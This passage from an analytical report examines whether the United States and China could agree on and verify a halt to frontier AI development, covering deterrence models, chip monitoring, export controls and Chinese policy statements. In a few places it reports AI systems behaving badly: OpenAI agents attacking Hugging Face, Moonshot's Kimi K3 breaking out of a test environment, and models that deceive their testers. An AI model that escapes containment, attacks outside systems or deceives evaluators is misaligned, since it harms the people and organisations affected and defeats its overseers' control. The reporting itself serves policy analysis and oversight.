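| Month in which the follower starts cheating | Months it needs to catch the leader | Detection rate needed per month | Payoff from the pause after paying for monitoring |
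|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Suppose the follower considers cheating in month 12. It would catch up in 8.6 months, so inspectors need a detection rate of 0.383/8.6, or about 0.045 a month. Monitoring at that rate lowers each country's payoff by 1.20, to 1.30, which is still better than the 1.0 from racing. By month 24, adequate monitoring lowers the payoff by 1.80, to 0.70, so both countries would rather race. Racing becomes the better option after month 18.9, but Plan A's pause would last five years, and the halt that MIRI wants could last for decades.

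That date depends heavily on assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last at least until month 31.8, close to the end of the 36-month pause in the example. If it costs twice as much, neither country joins. If the leader needs two months to restart after a detection, the limit falls to month 10.9. Committing both countries to the same safety research, and checking that they do it, makes cooperation more valuable and moves the limit to month 25.5. Gan chose the monitoring cost and the national payoffs for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, but it too depends on computing power continuing to grow. A halt that capped chip production would slow or stop the shrinking.

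Gan's standard of deterrence would also alarm anyone who thinks one successful breakout could be fatal. A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable in theory, but a government that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of success. To cut that chance to 10% at the start of the pause, inspectors would need a detection rate six times as high. At Gan's prices, this would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

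Other assumptions make the problem look worse than it may be. Gan treats being overtaken as defeat, but in his simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If reaching that level first is all that matters, the follower gains little by cheating.

Fear of catastrophe can also make the agreement hard to enforce, however good the inspectors are. When Gan replaces his mild risks with those of the underlying scenario, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than restart the race and make things worse. Its threat to restart is therefore not believable. Safety research during the pause eventually makes it believable, and the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Gan's game leaves out sanctions and sabotage,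 which could punish cheating without restarting the race.

### When neither country is ahead

A country with a lead in AI has more time to detect cheating, because a rival that cheats must first catch up. If the two countries are level, the one that secretly restarts development is ahead from the first day. If being ahead were enough to win, no amount of monitoring could deter a country from cheating.

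An agreement between equals therefore works only if a small lead isn't decisive. In Gan's model, the lead a cheat needs for a lasting advantage must be at least 6.89 months of progress, the same critical window as before. If six months is enough, the agreement never works. If it takes 12 months, the agreement can last until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8. In the 12-month case, the time left to respond after d months of pause is 12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12)), which is 12 months at the start, 7.0 after a year and 3.9 after two.

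There is less time to detect cheating when the two countries have similar computing power, even if one is still behind. A follower that is six months back but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Goldstein and Salib argue that a truce makes more sense as China draws level, but Washington would then also have less time to react if Beijing broke the agreement.

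### Should a halt disable chips as well as watch them?

Governments could also make cheating physically harder. Under one proposal, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip could report what the chip is doing or block forbidden work. If the processors only report, each state keeps full use of its chips, and the deterrent to cheating is the threat that the others will restart too. If they also enforce rules, a state can't simply restart on its own, because changing the rules takes the approval of all or most parties.

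*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that an agreement based on reporting alone would probably be more stable than one with enforced rules. When one state finds that another is cheating, it can immediately put its own chips back to work, so the cheating state gains only a small lead. Under enforced rules, a state might secretly find a way round the restrictions on its own chips while its rivals' chips remained locked. It could then pull ahead while its rivals worked out how to unlock theirs.

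The model behind this argument gives the status quo a value of 1, and a state keeps the agreement if defecting is worth less than that. The value of defecting is the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by the state's chance of winning if it defects first. Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If reporting holds the defector's chance of winning to 60%, defection is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.81, and the state stays in. If a secret way around enforced rules raises that chance to 85%, defection is worth about 1.15, and the state leaves. The 60% and 85% are illustrative, and the argument depends on how large the difference between them would be in practice.

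A serious weakness of relying on reporting alone is that every party keeps all its chips and can race at full speed as soon as the agreement collapses. Enforced rules would slow that collapse. They would also be the better choice if a state could win, or do catastrophic damage, within hours of breaking out of the agreement, before anyone could respond. The 2025 analysis described such speed as implausible at the time.

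Governments could go further and dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would leave others plenty of time to intervene. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using existing AI. Dismantling would also make an inaccurate chip census more dangerous, since 300,000 hidden chips would give a country a far greater advantage over a rival that had destroyed its own.

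### China and Russia

Tracking new chips works best while everyone depends on the same few suppliers, and China is trying to end that dependence. Chan (2026) told a US congressional committee that China is developing every layer of AI for itself, including chips. Asia Times reported that after Washington said it would allow exports of Nvidia's H200 chips, Chinese authorities asked large technology companies to consider domestic chips first. Foreign sales records don't cover chips that China makes and uses at home. Inspectors would need permanent access to Chinese factories, and China would be more likely to cheat by under-reporting a known plant's output than by running a secret plant.

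Some of the computing power available to Chinese companies is outside China. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech trained AI systems on about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A census would therefore have to record who uses the chips in third countries as well as who owns them.

China's civilian data-centre construction is fairly visible. Hanso's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025) describes a national plan for eight computing hubs and ten large clusters of data centres. Closed military sites are harder to assess because satellite images can show construction but not what happens inside. Webster speculates in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a huge complex near the capital could conceal an AI project, but acknowledges that there is no public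 evidence of large-scale AI computing there.

Human sources are also likely to reveal less in a closed institution. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. In China or Russia, the government's presence could frighten the researcher into silence. Beijing would face a similar problem with secret American programmes. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume the other is hiding chips.

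Russia's stock of AI chips is much smaller, but the records are poor. Koopmanschap and Barten give no separate figure for Russia in their account of Epoch's count. If Russia had one chip in every thousand worldwide, that would still be about 20,000, twice the number that satellites can reliably find even when they are all in one place. Smuggling, which became widespread after Washington tightened its controls on AI chips, makes sales records even less reliable. Intelligence agencies would have to supply much of the information that records provide elsewhere.

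### Research and small training runs

Algorithmic research is the hardest activity to verify. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had made about half of those innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. He considers clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". They would also be legal under the MIRI draft, so inspectors would have to show that someone was using permitted hardware for forbidden work.

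The later stages of secret research are easier to spot because researchers would eventually need more chips to find out whether their ideas worked. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important improvements show their full benefit only at scale. Inspectors might also notice an unfamiliar method in a declared training run, which would suggest that somebody had been doing banned research.

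A legal ban would deter many people. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. The ban would have the least effect on the most dangerous kind of project, one that a government runs, because the researchers would have no reason to fear that government's police. AI systems that do research make the problem harder, because a state can easily copy them and can hide them more easily than a team of scientists. But inspectors could monitor AI systems much more intrusively than people without raising the same legal and moral objections.

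Progress in algorithms also undermines the checks on hardware. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, a training run that takes 10,000 H100s today will take about 370 in three years, far too few for satellites to detect reliably. According to the 2025 analysis of hardware guarantees, this is partly offset because the same advances help whoever has the most chips, so the best-equipped developers stay ahead and can build defences. That requires them to keep developing more capable systems. Under a halt, those who comply would stop, while a small secret project would need fewer chips each year to overtake them.

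## What have China's leaders and AI companies said about slowing down?

Chinese leaders' public statements about the danger are imperfect evidence of what they believe. Throughout 2026, Chinese leaders said that AI must stay under human control, while Chinese officials and state media rejected American companies' calls to slow down. In the main statements, none of them accepted or rejected a halt that would bind both countries.

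### Xi on human control

The clearest Chinese support for slowing down came from Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In February, he told People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's main newspaper, that it would be better to slow down slightly and make AI safe than to rush and put humanity in irreversible danger. He wanted an international body with real power to coordinate AI governance. He also doubted that today's method of training models on human feedback would work for superintelligence. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an English version of the interview, carries a note that the views aren't necessarily the newspaper's.

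Xi Jinping told a national AI conference in July that "we should ensure that AI is always under human control," according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint (2026). He also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others, a jab at American controls on chip exports. A speech by Xi isn't law, but Chinese officials take direction from it, so it has more authority than a newspaper column or a spokesman's answer.

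Xi repeated his point about human control at the White House on 24 September, as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported, and again when he met Trump in Shenzhen in November. The phrase commits China to very little, because a government can keep AI under human control by stopping development but can also claim to do so while adding safeguards to ever more powerful systems. Xi has hardly varied his wording, so his speeches are weak evidence that he has become more worried since July.

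### The rejection of American calls to slow down

Amodei published his call for pacing on Saturday 12 September, and other American AI leaders soon backed him. His plan would also have preserved the American lead over China. Beijing reacted within two days.

On Monday, Reuters asked the Foreign Ministry about the American proposals. A spokesman answered that threat narratives, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Poe Zhao, a Chinese technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express. Reports differ on how harsh the spokesman was. The Wall Street Journal says he called the American appeals "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook. The Insider, citing the Washington Post, attributes the Cold War phrase to a column in Global Times, a state-run newspaper. The source matters because a columnist, unlike a spokesman, doesn't give the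 government's official position.

Zhao thinks the ministry was objecting to how the Americans framed the issue, not taking a position on any particular way of slowing down. That seems right, because Amodei had combined pacing with measures to hold China back, so Beijing could reject his plan without revealing what it thinks of mutual restraint. Trump rejected a slowdown on the same day, so there was no American offer for Beijing to accept.

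Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* describes an article in which the state-run newspaper China Daily accused the American companies of trying to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors excited. "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global," the newspaper wrote. It also called for the United States and China to cooperate on risks that neither could manage alone. China Daily publishes in English for foreign readers, so the article is better evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to hear than of what its leaders believe.

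Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article that same weekend in China Cyberspace, a journal under China's internet regulator. He called AI the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and the main field of technological competition between great powers. He warned that AI could threaten Party rule, critical infrastructure, data security and the military, especially if foreign adversaries exploited it. He accused some countries of using national security as an excuse to deny advanced technology to others.

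The Insider presents Chen's article as a direct response to the American initiative, but the passage it quotes is about export controls. Chen's article also appeared about a day after Amodei's essay, so he may well have written it before the essay came out. A minister's signed article has no legal force, but it is a good guide to what the security services worry about. Chen worried about foreign adversaries at least as much as about AI escaping control.

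### Guidance that names the dangers, and laws that don't limit development

In September, on the day the Foreign Ministry rejected the American calls, Beijing published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. It lists many of the same dangers, including recursive self-improvement, models that deceive the people testing them, and models that break out of test environments. It also asks developers to check safety during training. The 2025 version had already warned, less specifically, that AI might suddenly become much more intelligent, acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control.

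The framework comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, and is only guidance. Zhao points out that it gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to observe training.

China's binding rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China. Regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, and some services need a security assessment before launch. But the rules Zhao describes don't limit how capable a model may become, and much of their content wouldn't apply to a laboratory that trained a model without offering it to the public. Beijing would need new laws to carry out a halt, though it already has officials who know how to inspect AI companies.

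Newer measures focus on misuse and exports. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The draft could also restrict overseas use of "world-leading" language models. In early November, an official at the state planning agency said China would build security into the development process and that the agency was speeding up new safety standards.

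Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have responded by releasing models with weaker offensive hacking abilities, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model. This shows that Beijing can influence what Chinese companies release even before a rule takes effect, but it isn't evidence that China is willing to stop building stronger models. One analyst told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards hacking abilities as strategic assets, which would be a reason to keep developing them at home.

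### An AI dialogue and an incident channel

The US and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI before they agreed on any measures. After Trump's state visit to Beijing in May, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed that the countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, 2026). In September, negotiators agreed to open a dialogue on shared goals and threats, and the United States proposed that each side notify the other of certain AI incidents affecting national security. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two leaders approved a channel for such notifications at their Washington summit.

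Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, wanted to discuss uncontrollable AI agents and the misuse of AI by groups outside government, including hackers. Zhao considers these the most practical starting points. He notes that experts have also suggested discussing AI in nuclear command and other military systems, but neither government had adopted those ideas at the time.

An incident channel could make a later halt easier, because officials would get used to sharing bad news and would know whom to call. But it can't verify anything, because each government decides what to report, and one running a secret project would have no reason to mention it.

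### Qiushi warns of an "intelligence explosion"

On 16 November, an article in Qiushi, the Party's flagship journal of theory, discussed an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway recursive self-improvement. It warned that AI might then develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to a summary by jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. The China analyst Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet that authoritative.

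The article doesn't call for slowing down, and there are other reasons not to make too much of it. Some Chinese readers take the term it uses in the looser sense of a burst of intelligence, and others may see the piece as the journal's own view, not a change of policy. Qiushi also publishes individual experts. A month earlier it ran a network scientist's plan for linking computing centres across the country, which Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* discusses. Still, the Party's theorists would only print a warning of human extinction deliberately. The article makes it safer for Chinese officials and scientists to raise the subject, even if it doesn't tell them what to do about it.

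### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Trump's claims about their AI discussions grew over the next day. He first told NBC that both leaders thought it would be good to set at least minimal limits. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. On 20 November he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". He said of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super." He gave no details of the guardrails and no date for negotiating them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

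Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI must not act autonomously in major military operations. He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers the interview.

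The Chinese account is more cautious. The official readout from the state news agency Xinhua, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), mentions neither guardrails nor military AI. In it, Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, and Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence", farm products and energy. The only new document both sides promised was an action plan for relations in general.

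Beijing has not publicly committed itself to limits on AI or to human involvement in military decisions, so Washington would find it hard to accuse China of breaking a promise on either. Xi may still have agreed to everything the Americans described, since the readout is short and could have left it out. Washington hadn't committed itself to much either. The White House had yet to publish a readout when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared, and it had tightened its chip controls days before the meeting. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump used the same summit to oppose global regulation of AI.

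The next chance to fill in the details was the G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi were due to meet in mid-December for the fourth time in 2026.

An article by Fu Xiaoqiang, published a week after Shenzhen, suggests how Chinese officials may prefer to respond to AI's dangers. Fu heads a think tank with ties to China's intelligence services. He warned on the front page of the Central Party School's newspaper that institutions are lagging behind technology, as Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reported. He proposed faster legislation, stronger Party leadership, less dependence on foreign technology, and a national network that uses AI to detect threats.

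### Does Beijing think the danger is far off?

*China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) argues that America's AI executives and China's leaders have different fears, and that the leaders worry about faked videos of politicians, chatbots that give the wrong answer about Taiwan, and unrest that could threaten the Party. Chan says Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, but they have less computing power and are progressing more slowly. They therefore think takeoff, the point at which AI improves itself too fast for people to keep control, is a long way off. Policymakers seem to agree. A government that holds this view has little reason to slow down now and good reason to catch up.

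Engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told the Wall Street Journal that they were months or more behind the Americans, and some thought the technology too immature to pose an existential threat soon. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy, suggested to the newspaper that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced. If she is right, Chinese developers will become more worried as their own models improve, but by then they would also have more to gain from breaking a halt.

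The opposing view is that concern about loss of control is already growing. Chan himself reports some signs of this, which he calls limited. Chinese state media covered the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face in July, and a senior official at the internet regulator later cited such incidents in a warning about "extreme loss of control". Chan was writing in mid-September, before the Qiushi article and the planning agency's new promises, so the case for this view is stronger now. Chinese developers also can't dismiss escapes as an American problem, because Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK government's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to break into other companies' websites.

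Both views can be true, because how likely a catastrophe is and when it would happen are separate questions. A government might think that superintelligence would probably escape control and also that nobody will build it for fifteen years. It might then readily promise never to build superintelligence but refuse to sign anything like the MIRI draft, whose compute ceiling would stop the work the country's companies do today.

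China's record on hacking tools suggests that when an American AI capability frightens it, it may build its own version before restricting access. When Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that finds security flaws automatically, Beijing was alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match it. Z.ai said in August that it had. The commerce ministry proposed banning exports of such tools only after that. This is one case, and hacking tools don't threaten their owner as superintelligence might, but it gives some reason to doubt that fear alone would bring China into a halt.

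China's warnings have changed faster than its policy. The government has issued new guidance, is preparing standards and has drafted an export ban, but it has not proposed a limit on how powerful a model a Chinese company may train. In October it issued guidelines for a national computing network, and Xi praised the computing industry's growth while visiting a hub in Inner Mongolia, although he warned against disorderly expansion. For now, the catch-up view explains Beijing's actions better than growing concern does, since that concern mainly accounts for its new vocabulary.

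### Do Chinese laboratories aim at superintelligence?

China's leading AI companies now take AGI seriously, though several experts used to insist that China didn't, as Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI*. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, and others say AGI is their goal. In July, Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie told employees that the company would spend the next two years on AI that can improve itself, and would put billions into safety, including research on how models reach decisions. By November he was calling self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warning that it would make human oversight harder, according to Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

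Superintelligence comes up less often. One observer, jacquesthibs, has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, though he adds that opinion can shift quickly.

A laboratory that automates AI research is doing what a halt is meant to stop, whatever it calls the work and whatever its founders expect to result. The MIRI draft avoids having to establish what developers believe by presuming intent from the size of the training run. But those beliefs could still make compliance harder, because researchers who don't think they are building superintelligence would see a halt as a ban on ordinary work and would have less reason to report colleagues who carried on.

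### Is China racing?

Many Americans reason that the United States can't slow down because China won't. Critics reply that American companies exaggerate the race for their own benefit. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument about China to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI later told members of Congress that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. His company won a $249 million defence contract in the same period. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

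This is good evidence that companies profit from talk of a race, but it doesn't show that there is no race, because they could profit from such talk even if it were true. Chinese officials also talk about rivalry. Chen called AI a new arena of strategic competition between great powers, and Xi has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally. They describe a contest over chips, industry and national strength but, at least in the public record, not a race to be first to superintelligence.

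In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian criticizes Americans for repeatedly saying that China was catching up or about to win, even though evaluations over the past year consistently found Chinese models behind American ones. She thinks they mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities, and treat single examples as representative. When people in Washington told her that the United States needed a bigger lead before it could slow down, she asked how big, and nobody had a clear answer.

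Chinese companies have the opposite condition, since they want to close the gap before they consider slowing down. The same gap can't satisfy both governments, so if each waits until it is satisfied with its position, neither will stop, even if both come to believe the warning in Qiushi.

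## On what terms might China join a halt?

Beijing has neither accepted nor rejected a halt that binds both countries. Its decision depends a lot on what Washington offers and on how Chinese leaders judge their position in the AI race. They have good reason to stop the race if they expect to stay behind, but may prefer to wait if they expect to catch up.

### How far behind is China?

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI figures in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026). Epoch uses public release dates, and ChinaTalk adds about two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months, whereas Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. At the end of November, Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, according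 to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

The gap in computing power is much wider. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute, IFP estimates that this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. It estimates that Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones.

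According to ChinaTalk, following closely has other advantages, because a company that waits a few months can buy the same training data for much less and use methods that others have already proven.

These estimates rest on thin evidence, but they suggest that American companies could give up half their compute and lose only about three months of their lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling of compute adds the same amount of progress, each is worth a little over three months.

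China can't make enough advanced chips, and the United States won't sell it the best ones. Trump has been willing to sell it Nvidia's H200, which is a generation old. Chinese companies want computing power now. They have reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. But the Chinese government wants to stop depending on the United States. It has avoided the H200 in order to develop its own chip industry, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

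Until November, Chinese companies could also rent chips they couldn't buy. A US rule from October 2023 barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were for a Chinese company, but it didn't specify whether renting counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then joined the leading importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

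A new rule from the US Commerce Department, in force since 19 November 2026, aims to close this route. Suppliers need a licence if they know a data centre anywhere in the world will use their advanced chips to give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Brazil and the four Asian countries, with an exception for some American companies.

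The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had previously told companies its export controls didn't cover supplying computing capacity, and had backed a bill to extend its authority. The limit is also far looser than a halt would be. At the speeds the MIRI draft assumes, 750 H100s would reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 16 days.

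### What would Beijing lose and gain?

A halt now would end China's chance to overtake the United States just as its advantages are becoming clearer. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, a Brussels Times opinion article on the September summit, argues that China is closing the gap in models and adding power generation much faster than the United States. American data centres also face more local opposition, which blocked or delayed some 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026.

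In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American visitor recalls a conversation in Beijing about how the Cold War superpowers took over ten years after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to coordinate on nuclear weapons. His Chinese counterpart replied that this "did not end well" for the Soviets. This is only one conversation, but it suggests why the weaker side might not find arms control reassuring.

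A decisive American lead would hurt China more than almost anyone, and a halt would remove that danger without China having to win the race. A halt could also protect the Communist Party from AI that nobody controls. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the Party's core interest is staying in power, which a rogue AI could threaten by causing chaos across the country. It adds that Party leaders probably worry less about Chinese laboratories, which they believe they can handle, than about an American one rushing out a dangerous model under pressure from investors. If so, Beijing should value a halt mainly because it would restrain American companies. But this is a guess about the Party's interests, and its leaders have not said it themselves.

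Staying in second place may also be less of a disadvantage for China than it sounds. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs $5. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models, the American share of traffic has fallen from about 70% to about 30% in a year, according to The Brussels Times. If a halt left existing models in use and no better ones arrived, companies would have to compete more on price, which would favor Chinese companies. But American companies would keep their strong position at the expensive end of the market.

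### Could pressure bring China in?

Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that Beijing will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to threaten "throttling", a deliberate squeeze on China, to encourage a deal that binds both countries. China would get relief from that threat and an end to the race on equal terms. Their proposal concerns pacing, but China's objection to second place applies even more to a halt, which could last for decades.

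The threat would work only if Beijing believed that the pressure would hurt and that signing would end it. The shortage of chips makes it plausible that the pressure would hurt, but China can apply pressure too. It supplies rare earths for missiles and drones, along with many components for American data centres. Under last year's trade truce, it kept exporting rare earths in return for lower tariffs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that Washington "has to tread carefully" because of these tools.

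Beijing also has reason to doubt that relief would last, because Congress or a later president could reverse it. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* predicts that Congress will add further export controls to the annual defence bill, and that both Trump and the next president will struggle to combine such controls with warmer relations.

Some defenders of export controls argue more simply that a country losing the race has a reason to call it off. The two-state illustration gives this some support. With a 5% risk of catastrophe, a state prefers a halt to an open race unless its chance of winning is above 74%, so China should want the halt.

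But the same calculation applies to the United States, which would rather race if controls push its chance of winning above 74%. Both countries prefer a halt only while China's chance of winning is between 26% and 74%, so controls that work too well remove the American reason to offer one. Controls don't have this effect if both governments put the risk at 10% or more.

A state also has to believe that it will soon lose something decisive. Chinese officials mostly describe a long industrial contest instead, and a government that expects its position to improve over time can wait. In a contest like that, export controls slow China down for now but also push it to build the industry that will free it from them.

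Critics add that a deal needs trust as well as leverage. They argue that neither the Biden nor the Trump administration restricted chips to negotiate a joint pause, so Beijing has little reason to see the controls as the start of a negotiation. Some supporters of pressure doubt that a good deal is available anyway. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* judges that Beijing has little willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety.

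Pressure on China will also weaken as it learns to make its own chips. Goldstein and Salib argued in 2025 that Chinese advances make collaboration more sensible for Washington, so the United States may most want a deal when it has the least power to secure one. A deal that China had signed only to relieve the pressure would then be at risk, though it could survive if Chinese leaders had meanwhile come to fear superintelligence for their own reasons.

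### Pacing within the American lead

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes a plan that would begin without China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, frontier companies would first give outside evaluators permanent access to their work, much like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Meanwhile, the democracies would keep a lead "as large as possible" by withholding chips and stopping smuggling and unauthorised distillation.

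Amodei's plan offers China very little. China would have to accept staying behind and trust the United States not to exploit its lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. The question is fair, since the plan is to seek China's cooperation later.

The plan's great practical advantage is that American companies could start on it without Beijing's consent. But their lead over China limits how much time they can gain. Suppose China continues at its old speed while the United States slows to a fraction v of its own. After T months, the United States has given up (1 − v)T months of progress, and China catches up when that equals the original lead. The United States therefore can't delay by more than its lead without falling behind, however slightly it slows down. Amodei thinks an extra year or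 two would greatly reduce the risk, but he estimates that the lead is rarely more than six to 12 months.

Chinese progress might slow as well, which would extend the American lead. According to ChinaTalk, if American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. Learning from American models is worth roughly that much to them, so the balance might hardly change. Limits on American compute would use up part of the lead, but probably not all of it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

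That is a good argument for modest pacing but not for a halt, because Chinese companies can also do their own research, and over decades they would pass a rival that had stopped.

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asks Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next one. He also said that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, a delay he called "very substantial" in such a close race. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary by thezvi, objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence while trying to show others how to do it responsibly. Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that the United States is about to stop if its cautious companies behave this way.

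Even if China joined a slowdown on these terms, the arrangement would be unlikely to last once China caught up, because the United States would no longer have the lead that made slowing down acceptable.

### Starting with dialogue

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wanted the two governments to start with much smaller steps. Before their September talks, it proposed an emergency line for AI, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" and a working group on how each side tests and restricts its models. It also suggested that both countries publish their research on controlling AI, and that Trump and Xi issue a joint statement about loss of control.

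China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published a post that many observers took as a signal of China's conditions. CCTV said that talks must separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and that the United States must first show that any rules bind its own companies. It also called for independent audits of firms such as Anthropic.

The think tank believes Washington has largely met the second condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. The US government has also restricted the release of some American models while exempting Chinese models whose weights are public. A sceptical Chinese official could reply that one state's law is not a national commitment, and that the audits it requires are more than a year away.

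The first condition suits an emergency line much better than a halt. The MIRI draft would ban any training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose, and China could call most of that work ordinary competition. In September the two governments approved a channel for reporting incidents, but Xi did not agree to slow AI down.

Because talks commit China to so little, Beijing can accept them without believing much about superintelligence, and China could catch up without upsetting the arrangement. A halt would become more likely only if the talks changed what Chinese leaders believe. Helen Toner, who heads a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told the think tank's readers that this might happen if Americans honestly showed China what they are observing, including the Hugging Face attack. Such evidence could persuade Beijing that the danger is closer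 than it thought, which a chip embargo can't do.

Treasury Secretary Bessent's position shows how easily the two sides could reach a deadlock. "We can't pause," he said on 8 September, "because the Chinese won't pause." The think tank hopes Chinese cooperation would change his mind but admits that it might not.

### An equal seat on the council

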